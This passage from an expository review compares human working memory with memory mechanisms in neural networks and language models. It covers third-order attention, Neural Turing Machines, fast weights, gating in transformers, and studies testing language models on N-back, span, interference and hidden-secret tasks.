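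The simple explanation for this large drop is that, without the working memory layer, the model has no information about which two objects it has identified when it chooses the relation between them. The experiment shows that this information makes relations easier to name, but any other way of supplying it might have helped as much. The experiment included no delay, didn't compare the model's errors with human errors, and didn't test how much the layer can hold.

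Tresp and colleagues also suggest that the working memory layer corresponds to a network of prefrontal and parietal areas, and that probably only humans can form statements with a subject, predicate and object. They call their assignment of layers to brain areas speculative, and it can't be tested on the photographs. The role of working memory in the theory has also changed. In *The Tensor Brain* (Tresp, Sharifzadeh and colleagues, 2023), a "dynamic context layer" does a similar job, and *How the (Tensor-) Brain uses Embeddings and Embodiment to Encode Senses* (Tresp and Li, 2024) names only the representation and index layers as primary.

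### Attention to pairs and triples

Ordinary attention compares items in pairs, because each relevance score is the dot product of one query and one key. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied which tasks this makes difficult. They defined two tasks on a list of numbers. In the first, the network must report for each number whether adding some number in the list gives a multiple of a fixed value, such as 10. In the list 2, 8, 3, 6, 1, the numbers 2 and 8 match. In the second task, three numbers must add up to a multiple of the fixed value, as 3, 6 and 1 do.

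One can see why pairs suit attention by turning each number into an angle, so that 10 is a full turn. Let the query for angle A be (cos A, sin A) and the key for angle B be (cos B, −sin B). Their dot product is:

cos A cos B − sin A sin B = cos(A + B)

This reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the two angles add up to a whole number of turns, which means the two numbers match. Vectors with two entries are enough for a list of any length, provided the computation is precise enough.

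For triples, the corresponding score is cos(A + B + C), which expands into four terms, each a product of three factors, one for each number. A dot product of one query and one key can't compute this score for every combination, because the key for B doesn't depend on C. *Third-order attention* can compute it because it gives each item two keys and scores every pair of other items by multiplying three vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

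Sanford and colleagues proved that a single unit of third-order attention can solve the triple task efficiently. A single layer of ordinary attention needs longer vectors or more parallel attention units as the list gets longer. They conjecture that adding more layers doesn't remove this problem, but their proof doesn't establish what a language model with dozens of layers can do.

It also doesn't imply that language models have trouble with "John loves Mary". Sanford and colleagues showed that ordinary attention can find triples efficiently if the vectors contain suitable clues, or if the matching items are close together. They suggest that language models identify subjects, verbs and objects this way. Each occurrence of "loves" in a text also has its own stored vectors, so it can serve as the kind of tag that keeps "John loves Mary" separate from "Tom loves Wendy".

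The main obstacle to third-order attention is the amount of computation it requires. For a text of 1,000 words, ordinary attention computes up to a million scores, and third-order attention up to a billion. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls this a major bottleneck but describes a 2024 algorithm whose running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026) presents a design called Higher-Order Modular Attention and mentions poly-attention, a 2026 framework that treats ordinary and third-order attention as special cases of one method.

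This theory somewhat resembles relational complexity. In both, three interacting things are harder to handle than two, and the difficulty disappears if the relation can be split into pairs. But the limit that Sanford and colleagues proved depends on the length of the list being searched, and it falls between two and three. Adults can usually relate three things, and their difficulty with four or five doesn't require a long list.

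### Limits on related items

The bAbI results are a rough test of whether a third-order memory has a human-like limit. In the first three tasks, the answer depends on one, two or three sentences of the story. When Schlag and Schmidhuber trained a separate network for each task, the average error was 0.02%, 0.06% and 1.8%. Errors increase but remain rare, and the stories in the third task are also longer. The network can follow the facts one after another, so the tasks don't show how many things it can relate in a single step.

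The networks can hold far more facts than the roughly four chunks people can hold. A memory with 32 entries along each dimension has room for 1,024 orthogonal pairs of keys, so in principle it could store that many associations without interference. In practice the keys a network learns will overlap, and Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that the resources the tensor requires force them to keep the memory small, but nothing in the design suggests a limit near four.

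Such a network relates three things in each lookup because its designers gave the memory three dimensions. They also fixed the number of lookups in a row. A sharp drop in accuracy on questions that need a fourth link would therefore be weak evidence about people, since the designers could move the drop by changing one setting. A more informative experiment would train networks without fixing how they combine items, keep the number of stored facts constant, and vary how many of those facts must be considered together to answer a question. If accuracy fell at about four facts across networks of different sizes, it would be hard to dismiss the resemblance to people as a design choice.

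## Separate memory stores, attention and the control of access

Networks with third-order memories store facts in their own connections, and their designers fixed in advance which operations change those connections. Another approach gives a network a separate memory, like a computer's, and trains the network to control what it writes there and reads back. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) introduced the best-known network of this kind and compared it directly with human working memory. The network is named after Alan Turing's imaginary computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

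### How a Neural Turing Machine reads and writes

A Neural Turing Machine consists of a memory matrix and a *controller*, which is an ordinary neural network. Each row of the matrix is a location that holds one vector. At each step the controller produces a *weighting*, which gives every location a proportion, and the proportions add up to one. To read, the machine blends the vectors in those proportions:

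r = w(1) M(1) + w(2) M(2) + … + w(N) M(N)

To write, the controller also produces an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Each location i then changes, entry by entry:

M_t(i) = M_(t-1)(i) × (1 − w(i) e) + w(i) a

Suppose that during the sum 79 + 86, location 1 holds (3, 1), the code for a units digit of 5, and location 2 holds (0, 2), the code for a carry of 1. To change the carry to 0, coded as (1, 1), the controller sets both e and a to (1, 1) and puts the whole weighting on location 2. Location 2 becomes (1, 1), and location 1 stays the same. If the controller instead puts 0.9 of the weighting on location 2 and 0.1 on location 1, location 2 becomes (0.9, 1.1) and location 1 becomes (2.8, 1), so the write slightly distorts the code for the units digit.

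Graves and colleagues allowed this blurring because backpropagation adjusts a network by small amounts, and a weighting can move gradually from one location to another, unlike an all-or-nothing choice of location. When the weighting falls on a single location, the new vector replaces the old one, as in the delta rule with β = 1, with the weighting serving as the key.

The controller can find a location by its content or by its position. To search by content, it produces a vector, compares it with every location and uses softmax to turn the similarities into a weighting over the locations. This works badly for arithmetic, because a network that multiplies x by y has to find both variables whatever their values. The controller can therefore also move by position, shifting its previous weighting along by one or more places. Shifts can spread the weighting out. If each one leaves 80% on target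 and puts 10% on either side, two in a row leave only 66% on target. To sharpen the weighting, the controller can raise each weight to a power and rescale. Squaring the weights after the first shift would raise the 80% to 97%.

In one test, the network was trained to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors. It could then copy sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, while an LSTM's performance deteriorated rapidly beyond 20. The weightings showed that the network wrote each vector to the next location, returned to the start and read the locations in turn. Current language models can copy far longer lists, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

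*Memory and attention in deep learning* (Le, 2019) describes a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, which also tracks which memory locations are in use and the order in which it wrote to them. Le's own design adds a second memory that stores sets of weights for part of the controller, so the network can look up a procedure as well as data.

### Where the likeness to working memory ends

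Graves and colleagues describe working memory as short-term storage of information and "its rule-based manipulation". A Neural Turing Machine does both. It can put any vector in any location, so it can bind a value to a new variable, as a person does when carrying a 1 in addition. It separates a controller from memory, much as Baddeley and Hitch separated a central executive from separate stores. Unlike Hitch's simulated phonological loop, it learns to control its store, but that store is much less like human memory than the loop's is.

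The Neural Turing Machine's memory had 128 locations in the experiments by Graves and colleagues. They mention human capacity limits and write that "in our own work we are happy to exceed them". Adding locations doesn't require more slow weights, so the memory's size is purely an engineer's choice.

Nothing in the memory fades with time. If a location's proportion is zero, its contents stay the same however many steps go by, so the network does not need rehearsal. Keeping the controller busy during a delay, as psychologists do to block rehearsal in people, would leave the memory intact unless the controller wrote over it. The researchers also cleared the memory before every sequence, so earlier lists could not intrude as they can in people.

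The network can also make unusual mistakes. On a sequence of 120 vectors, it repeated one vector, which pushed all the later ones back a place. When the monkeys that Xie and colleagues studied got the order wrong, they usually moved a location to a neighbouring position in the sequence, although their sequences had at most three items. Both systems keep items in order, but in a network that steps through addresses, one error can misplace every later item.

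### The case for episodic memory

Attention reads from memory much as a Neural Turing Machine does when it searches by content, but it has no comparable control over writing. A transformer keeps all its keys and values unchanged until they fall outside the context window. A store that keeps so much is an odd model of working memory, and several researchers compare it with episodic memory instead.

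*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) proposes that the hippocampus and nearby regions store keys, while the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, stores values. It compares keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find a subject but doesn't describe it. Keys should be easy to tell apart, whereas values should preserve content. In a small simulation with two classes of event, training moved the keys for the two classes to opposite sides of the key space, while the values came to match the features that the network had to report.

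On this view, people forget mainly because they can't find a memory, not because they have lost it. Gershman and colleagues cite experiments by Shiffrin in which people saw a series of lists and had to recall the one before the last. Their success depended on the length of that list and not of the last one, so the last list had apparently not pushed the earlier one out. In another study, people learned where words had appeared. They recalled fewer locations as time passed, but those they did recall were as precise as before. A transformer similarly keeps everything in its window intact, so decay can't explain why it fails to use a fact there.

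Some of the evidence that the hippocampus stores the keys comes from rats that learned to expect a shock in one place. A day later they froze only there, but a week later they also froze in a different place. After a brief return to the original place, they again froze only there, unless they had hippocampal damage. Gershman and colleagues infer that the reminder activated the right key. The result shows that the hippocampus helps retrieve a specific memory, but it could do so by storing some of the memory's content as well as the key.

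In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) looked for episodic memory inside language models by studying *induction heads*, attention units that continue a sequence the model has already seen. If a text contains "light cat table water" and "cat" appears again later, an induction head finds the first "cat" and makes "table" a more likely prediction.

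People show a similar tendency in free recall, where they study a list of words and repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, and more often a later word than an earlier one. The *contextual maintenance and retrieval model* explains this with a background context that drifts as each word appears:

t_i = ρ t_(i-1) + β c_i

Here t is the context and c is what the current word adds to it. If β is 0.7 and successive words add unrelated vectors of length 1, ρ must be about 0.71 to keep the context at length 1. The context then overlaps by 0.71 with the context one word earlier, 0.51 with that two words earlier and 0.36 with that three words earlier. Recalling a word brings back its context, which cues the word's neighbours. This context cues later words more strongly than earlier ones because a word's own contribution enters the context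 only after the word has appeared.

The model links words to contexts, and contexts back to words, by adding outer products. Both sets of links are therefore fast-weight matrices. Ji-An and colleagues show that together they resemble two layers of attention without softmax. One layer finds the context in which a word occurred, and the other finds the words linked to that context.

They then fitted the model to the attention patterns of 12 language models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, its average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters. When they disabled the 10% of heads that the model fitted best, most of the language models benefited less from earlier text than when they disabled the same number of heads at random. These heads evidently matter, but Ji-An and colleagues caution that something other than the heads' human-like attention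 pattern may explain the effect.

Later work has extended the comparison. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) tracks the preference for neighbouring words during training. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) locates information about order, and the recovery of that information, in particular attention heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a link in amnesia between losing this kind of recovery and having poor episodic memory, which is a reason to regard such recovery as episodic.

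But a preference for neighbouring words is weak evidence about what kind of memory store a model has. Recurrent networks, which don't keep a growing list, show it too. Training a model to predict the next word also directly rewards it for looking at what followed the current word last time. And free recall doesn't test episodic memory alone, since Fiebig and Lansner reproduced several features of free recall with a model of working memory.

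### The case for working memory

A transformer uses its keys and values throughout the current task. They are available without a reminder, and they have no lasting effect on the slow weights when the text ends. In these respects they are more like working memory than like a person's memory of an event, which can survive for years and many changes of task.

Episodic memory also requires a distinction between what a person has in mind and what they must retrieve. A transformer has a similar distinction if the activations at the current token count as its working memory and the keys and values count as its episodic memory. The activations have a fixed size and contain whatever the attention layers have just retrieved. Gershman and colleagues discuss the related idea that, in people, short-term memory holds pointers to long-term memories instead of copies. This could explain why people sometimes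 notice that something has changed but can't say what.

The comparison would be even looser if Beukers and colleagues are right that people retrieve unattended items from episodic memory during working memory tasks. A single attention operation could then resemble both systems. The store of keys and values is large and keeps its entries throughout a text, as one would expect of episodic memory, but it is short-lived and used like working memory.

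### Exact stores and fixed-size stores

Fast weights make the opposite trade, accepting some interference in return for a fixed size. Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, compared attention with DeltaNet, a fast-weight network based on the delta rule, and with hybrids of the two. The table gives accuracy in finding facts in a text, and scores on two tasks that require a running tally, where 0 is chance:

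| Network | Finding facts | Odd or even number of 1s | Sums with a remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.7% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| DeltaNet | 17.4% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Hybrid with a short attention window | 19.8% | 100% | 97.0% |

The fact-finding models had 340 million trained weights, and the models for the tally tasks had only two or three layers. Extending the hybrid's attention window from 64 to 1,024 tokens raised its fact-finding score to 40.4% but eliminated much of the saving in computation.

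Keeping a tally means replacing an old value with a new one at every step, which people do in working memory when they count or carry a digit in arithmetic. Fast weights with the delta rule resemble human working memory more closely than attention does in this respect. Attention is better at recovering one exact detail from a long record, as episodic memory sometimes does.

Irie and colleagues relate their hybrid to *complementary learning systems*, an influential theory in which the hippocampus stores specific episodes and the neocortex learns general regularities. The brain needs both because a system that is good at one is bad at the other. Their hybrid divides the work differently, since both of its stores hold recent input from a single text. Neither gradually builds up general knowledge, which a network holds in its slow weights.

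They also tested a hybrid that kept the latest pairs in its attention window and moved older pairs into fast weights. This resembles the traditional idea that memories pass through a short-term store before reaching a long-term one. The hybrid scored only 3.3% and 27.8% on the tally tasks, because the fast weights received each input too late. The successful hybrid sent every input to both stores at once. The brain may also store things in parallel, since some patients with poor short-term memory have preserved long-term memory.

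In another experiment, a simulated agent saw a colour, spent 750 steps collecting apples as a distraction, and then had to choose the matching colour. A transformer that could look back over the whole episode did better than DeltaNet alone, but a hybrid with a window of only 64 steps came close to the transformer. Even with three layers, windows of that length can't reach back 750 steps, so the fast weights must have carried the colour. The ranking is uncertain because there were only three training runs and their results varied widely.

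Irie and colleagues suggest that a future network could retrieve selected memories from its fast weights and put them back into a small attention window. Attention would then serve as the working memory and fast weights as the larger store, reversing their roles.

### Gates in the brain and in networks

A small store needs some control over its contents, because new input would otherwise replace things that are still needed. In the 1-2-AX task, for example, a person sees a series of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, the target is an X that follows an A. If it was 2, the target is a Y that follows a B. The person has to remember the digit while replacing one letter with the next. A single gate for the whole memory would either keep out the letters or let them overwrite the digit.

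Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank proposed a solution in *Making working memory work* (2006). Their model divides the prefrontal cortex into groups of neurons called stripes, each with its own gate in the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain. A "Go" signal lets new information into a stripe, and a "NoGo" signal keeps the existing contents. To learn when to send each signal, the model uses dopamine, which indicates whether outcomes are better or worse than expected. One stripe can thus hold the digit while the letters in another change.

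O'Reilly and Frank wanted to explain the control of working memory without assuming a little man in the head who makes the decisions. Their model explains how a network could learn to control its own memory. It covers only part of what psychologists mean by a central executive, because a person still has to set the task and define success.

The gates of an LSTM do a similar job. Each unit has a stored value c, which changes as follows:

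c_t = r_t c_(t-1) + i_t z_t

Here z is new information, and r and i are gates between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. A unit can hold the carried 1 indefinitely if r = 1 and i = 0, and it replaces the old value with z if r = 0 and i = 1. A third gate controls how much of the stored value the unit passes on. In Gated DeltaNet, α and β similarly control what stays in the fast weights and what enters them, and the query selects what comes out.

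The LSTM and the brain model are alike mainly in function. An LSTM can set each unit's gates separately and open them partway, while the brain model opens or closes a whole stripe. LSTMs also learn by backpropagation, whereas the brain model learns from reward. Graves and colleagues compare the LSTM with a closely related brain model by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, also called *Making Working Memory Work*. They note that this model has gated slots like their own network but no sophisticated way of addressing them, which limits it to fairly simple items.

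### A transformer that learned to gate

An ordinary transformer has no part designed to gate working memory. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) lists such gating as a missing component and argues that attention can approximate many tasks without containing the mechanisms they require. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer could learn such gating through training.

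They adapted a task that researchers use with people. The network has to remember one symbol in each of two registers. At every turn it receives an instruction, a register and a symbol, and must judge whether the symbol matches the one in that register. "Store" means that the new symbol then replaces the old one, and "ignore" means that it does not. In this example, register 0 starts with symbol 4 and register 1 with symbol 3:

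| Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | Registers 0 and 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| store | 0 | 5 | different | 5 and 3 |
| store | 1 | 3 | same | 5 and 3 |
| ignore | 1 | 4 | different | 5 and 3 |
| ignore | 0 | 5 | same | 5 and 3 |

The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each, and the analysed model reached 100% accuracy. Its first layer gathered the instruction, register and symbol of each turn into one vector. In the second layer, turns marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and those marked "ignore" received 0.4%.

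To test whether these patterns caused the answers, Traylor and colleagues ran the network on two sequences that differed in one word and copied selected vectors from one run into the other. When they changed "store" to "ignore" only in the keys of the relevant turn, attention always moved away from that turn. When they changed the register only in the query, attention moved to the latest symbol in the other register, and the answer changed accordingly. They conclude that keys act as input gates, which determine what the network can later retrieve, and queries act as output gates, which determine what it reads. This is direct evidence about the computation because the experiment altered the network's internal steps.

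The transformer's input gate differs from the one in the basal ganglia model, where a symbol enters the stripe and replaces the old one only if the gate is open. The transformer keeps every symbol, including those it should ignore. When the researchers changed the register in the keys of the latest stored turn, attention shifted to an earlier turn with the right register, which shows that the outdated symbol was still available. The network behaves as if it updates a register, but it searches a complete record for the latest relevant entry, which is closer to episodic retrieval than to overwriting.

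Not every transformer learns this gating method, and a network can do well on the task without it. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more transformers from different random starting points. Five reached 100% accuracy on the task, and three of those quickly passed both tests for gating. The other 15 reached between 94% and 99.99% accuracy, but many failed the gating tests, with scores as low as 49%.

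Traylor and colleagues trained each network on 100,000 sequences, repeated 60 times, which is far more practice than any person would need. They didn't compare the networks' mistakes with people's, or test the networks with more registers or unfamiliar symbols. They mention that similar transformers did well on a simpler task with one register but struggled with sequences unlike those in training. The experiment also doesn't show whether large language models, which learn mostly from ordinary text, develop such gates.

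## Whether language models have a human-like capacity limit

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every piece of text in its context window, so its design gives no reason to expect a limit of three or four items. Early tests nevertheless seemed to find a limit of about that size. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) gave the N-back task to GPT-3.5, a model then used in ChatGPT. For each N from 1 to 3, they showed it 50 series of 24 letters, one letter at a time. In each series, eight letters matched the letter N places back.

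They scored the answers with d′, which measures how well someone tells matches from non-matches. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Someone who catches half of the matches and wrongly reports a match for 16% of the other letters gets about 1. GPT-3.5's d′ fell as N rose and reached about 1 at N = 3, where human performance also drops sharply. Gong and colleagues concluded that the model had a capacity limit strikingly similar to the human one, and suggested that the underlying mechanisms might be partly similar.

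The figure of three depends on the researchers' choice of a d′ of 1 as the sign of a limit. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 in the same study, but the cost kept the researchers from testing it beyond N = 3.

### Doing the wrong task

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models had misunderstood the instructions. They used the same letter series but also made the models name the earlier letter, as in "k and a are different". This shows which letter a model retrieved as well as whether its verdict was right.

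On the 2-back task, the weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter only 9% of the time. It nearly always named the letter just before the current one, so it was doing the 1-back task. Gemma 2 27B, which scored about as well as GPT-3.5, started with the right task and drifted into the 1-back task about halfway through a series. Hu and Lewis could also push it toward the 1-back task by filling its answer history with 1-back answers. If a person made errors like these, a psychologist would explain the task again before drawing conclusions about memory.

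Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy declined gradually as N grew, with no sharp drop around three or four. It named the right letter 99% of the time at N = 2, 93% at N = 3, and 57% at N = 10. Accuracy at N = 10 was 72% when the model first saw worked examples of all the easier versions. Guessing among about 20 letters would give about 5%.

### Old values against new ones

Another kind of test gives a model many values for the same thing and asks for one of them. Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when old information disrupts memory for newer information, and *retroactive interference* when the reverse happens. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested proactive interference. A model read a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock", then had to give the latest value for each category. There were 46 categories, with between 3 and 400 values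 each.

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values, so going from 4 values to 40 lowered it about as much as going from 40 to 400. Larger models declined more slowly. Most mid-sized models began with perfect accuracy and fell to zero or near zero by 400 values. The wrong answers were mainly earlier values of the same category. Accuracy also fell when the researchers held text length constant, so length alone can't explain the decline. Telling the models to disregard the outdated values helped very little.

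In earlier human experiments that Wang and Sun cite, performance levels off as outdated information accumulates. They attribute this to people detaching an old value before storing a new one, much as the delta rule does. A transformer has no such step, because it keeps every old entry. But this comparison between people and transformers concerns only the shape of the performance curve, since someone who can hold about four chunks could not keep 46 current values in mind, let alone through 18,400 entries.

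In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, similar streams with up to 300 values for each of 46 categories, and asked for either the first value or the latest one. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model resisted interference better when recalling first values, whereas in people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse.

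The gap varied widely between models. On a scale that combines accuracy at all loads and has a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and only 22.0 for latest values. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 and 170.3, so losing track of the latest value is not inevitable in a language model.

The reversal of the human pattern is also less clear than it looks. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that extended earlier learning can make old information the stronger source of interference in people too, and a latest value that follows 299 others is an extreme case of this. The first values may also be easier to retrieve, because all 46 seem to come together at the start of the stream, where a model could copy them as a list, while the latest values are scattered among the updates. Some scores also look odd. One small Llama model got 0% of the first values right with three values per category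 and 76% with 300, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers.

A limit on how many items a model can store does not easily explain the results for latest values. With 200 or more values per category, models tended to get either more than 85% of the categories right in a session or less than 5%. A model that could store only 20 items, for example, should get about 20 of the 46 categories right each time. The all-or-nothing results look more like Gemma's drift into the 1-back task, as though the model uses the same way of choosing values for every category in a session.

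### Spans far beyond the human range

If these declines came from a general limit on how much a model can hold, the same limit should appear in span tasks. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave several such tasks to six openly available models, in two sizes each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. In operation span, a person or model checks a series of sums and remembers a digit after each one. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, with approximate human scores:

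| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits in order | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

The models were far better than people at plain repetition and roughly comparable on the N-back task. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* found a similar split in 15 leading models, which were nearly perfect at repeating digits in order, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to reverse them. Models that were better at reversing digits also did better on two tests of abstract reasoning, Raven's matrices and ARC-AGI-1. Working memory scores also correlate with reasoning ability in people. The correlation in models doesn't show that being able to reverse digits causes good reasoning, because a generally better model could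 be better at both.

By May 2026, even the harder tasks in this group had become easy for the best models. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included forward and backward digit span, N-back up to N = 3, recalling a story and finding routes on a memorised map. The people recalled 6.88 digits on average, while all nine models recalled lists of 20 perfectly. With ordinary instructions, the models were close to perfect on all ten tasks. This conflicts with the reported collapse on reversed digits, perhaps because the lists or the models differed.

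### What each task demands

The conflicting results make sense if models rarely lose information from their input but sometimes retrieve the wrong part of it. To repeat a list in order, a model only has to find its current place in the list and copy the next item, which is almost exactly what induction heads do. To reverse the list, it has to find the previous item instead, and the input contains no sequence in that order to copy.

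In the N-back task, only the correct letter's distance from the current letter identifies it, and its neighbours are all plausible alternatives. This problem is much worse in the interference tests. After 300 values for "visual art", the category name matches all 300 entries equally well, and only their order distinguishes them. When text length was held constant, accuracy still fell as the number of competing entries rose, which fits this explanation.

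The models' errors fit it too. In Chattaraj and Raj's study, more than 99% of the wrong answers were values that had appeared earlier in the stream. People make similar errors on word lists, but we can't learn much about how either memory works from this similarity alone.

On this reading, the models have a limit that depends on how similar the stored entries are and on what the question asks for, not a limit of about four items. With 50 values per category, for a total of 2,300 entries, the 39 models still gave the right first value 96% of the time on average. Wang and Sun argue for a single limit on resistance to interference, because accuracy also declined when they increased the number of categories or the length of the values. But o1's scores are hard to reconcile with a single limit, because it ranked first of the 39 models at recalling first values and 35th at recalling the latest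 ones.

Language models also struggled to select the right information in other tests by de Langis and colleagues. In a card-sorting task, the participant must work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right. The six language models in the main comparison got between 12% and 52%, depending on the model and the instructions. In another task, the models had to respond to the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for the other response, the models got roughly 40–60% right, compared with 93–96% for people. People with greater working memory capacity tend to do better on tasks like these, but de Langis and colleagues found no such correlation in the models. Most of the models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

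### Adding a limit from outside

Wang and colleagues wanted models that forget as people do, because a simulated student with perfect memory is a poor guide to what real students will remember. They measured a model's likeness to people by comparing the distribution of its scores with the distribution of human scores. If scores could range from 0 to 20, and every person recalled 7 digits while a model always recalled 20, the distance between the distributions would be 13/20, or 0.65, and the likeness would be 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

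Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory changed most scores very little. On a task about who lives in which city, the instruction made GPT-5.4 less human-like. Showing the model transcripts of people doing the same task helped, but transcripts from a different memory task didn't.

A forced bottleneck worked better. The model read the material and wrote notes into a store with four entries, a number taken from Cowan's estimate. It then answered from the notes alone. This raised the likeness to human performance on digit span by up to 0.61, and it also helped with reversed digits, the N-back task and word recognition. Results on longer texts were mixed. The bottleneck limits the number of entries, but each entry is a free-form summary, so how much the model forgets depends largely on how it summarises.

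Wang and colleagues brought the models' scores closer to human ones, but the models still made different mistakes from people. When models with the bottleneck got a digit list wrong, they often left off the end. Models that had only been told to imitate limited memory tended to reproduce the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time in people, 94% in models with the bottleneck and 56% in models given only the instruction.

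Studies of reading have also had mixed results with human-like memory. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that language models have become worse at explaining human reading behaviour as they have become better at predicting words, partly because their short-term memory is stronger than a reader's. This suggests that weakening the models' memory would help, but Thamma and Heilbron (2026), in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, found that a fading memory made transformers worse at predicting how long people take to read, even though it helped them learn language.

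### Holding a fact without writing it down

All of these tests leave the relevant items in the model's context. In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that such tests measure the context window, because the model can look back at the list and a person can't. They designed three experiments in which the information the model needs is never in the text. The September 2025 version covers 17 models, including several from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

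In the number-guessing experiment, the conversation asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and includes a prewritten reply saying that it has. The researchers then asked "Is it 1?" 200 times, each time in a fresh copy of the conversation, and did the same for every other number. If the model has settled on a number and answers honestly, the ten proportions of "yes" answers should add up to 1. For seven of the models, they added up to 0 because the model always said no. The sum was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.195 for Llama 3.1 405B. The models said yes most often to the number 7.

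A total far from 1 is good evidence that the answers don't come from one chosen number, but a total near 1 doesn't show that they do, because a model that answers yes at random to one question in ten would also reach it.

In the second experiment, Huang and colleagues asked a model to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games and GPT-4o in 173. The researchers infer that the models had no object in mind and were only trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

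Their control experiment weakens this inference. When they named the object in every question, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 games. When they also supplied a ranking of the comparison objects by size, weight and so on, it did so in 145. Something other than the lack of a remembered object must therefore cause most of the contradictions.

The third experiment is a mathematical trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, A, B, C and D, and repeat them to make ABCDABCD. If it then moves one number to the end, the sequence becomes BCDABCDA. Moving the first three numbers somewhere into the middle leaves an A at each end. The model sets the first A aside, and the remaining steps remove everything except the last A, so the two numbers it reports should be the same.

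Without written reasoning, the models gave matching numbers in 0–26% of 150 attempts. When asked to reason step by step, ordinary models did so in 3–33%. Models trained to write long reasoning before they answer ranged from 36% for o4-mini to 100% for DeepSeek-R1. Matching numbers don't prove that a model carried out the steps, since a model that outputs "seven" twice also passes, and seven appeared in 68.5% of o4-mini's correct answers. Many people would also struggle to do the trick in their heads, because they would have to keep rearranging a list of up to eight numbers.

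### Whether earlier internal states can hold a secret

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to a basic flaw in the architecture. One objection is that a transformer's internal states persist. Suppose a text says "Work out 79 + 86, but don't write the answer." The network could compute 165 while processing that sentence and store the result in the keys and values there. Later positions could then read it, although the number appears nowhere in the text. In the two-register task, Traylor and colleagues' transformer did something similar when it gathered each turn's instruction, register and symbol into one vector for later use.

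The number of layers in a model limits how long a chain of steps it can complete without writing any of them down. A result computed in one layer is available only to higher layers at later positions, so each further unwritten step has to happen higher up in the network. Writing a result down avoids this limit, because the written word re-enters the network at the bottom layer. This could explain why the number trick, in which every step depends on the one before, was so much easier for models that wrote out their reasoning.

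Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, raise a different difficulty. The stored keys and values depend only on the text and the slow weights. Chance enters when the system picks the next word, and it affects the keys and values only through that word. The same is true of the matrix in a fast-weight layer. But a person can pick a number on a whim, and the choice leaves a trace in their brain that no one could work out from the conversation.

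Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose the conversation so far fits two secret words, and the correct reply to the next guess is different for each. A system that responds only to the conversation will behave the same way whichever word is the secret, so it can't be right in both cases. They conclude that no such system can leave the secret word undetermined by the conversation and also answer consistently.

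The argument works for a secret drawn at random, but it doesn't rule out every unwritten secret. A program that always plays Hangman with the word "apple" gives answers that depend only on the conversation. Those answers are always consistent, and a player who doesn't know the program can't tell which word it is using. A program could also vary its word by deriving it from the wording of the player's first message. A language model could in principle do the same in its stored states, so experiments are needed to determine whether models hold unwritten secrets.

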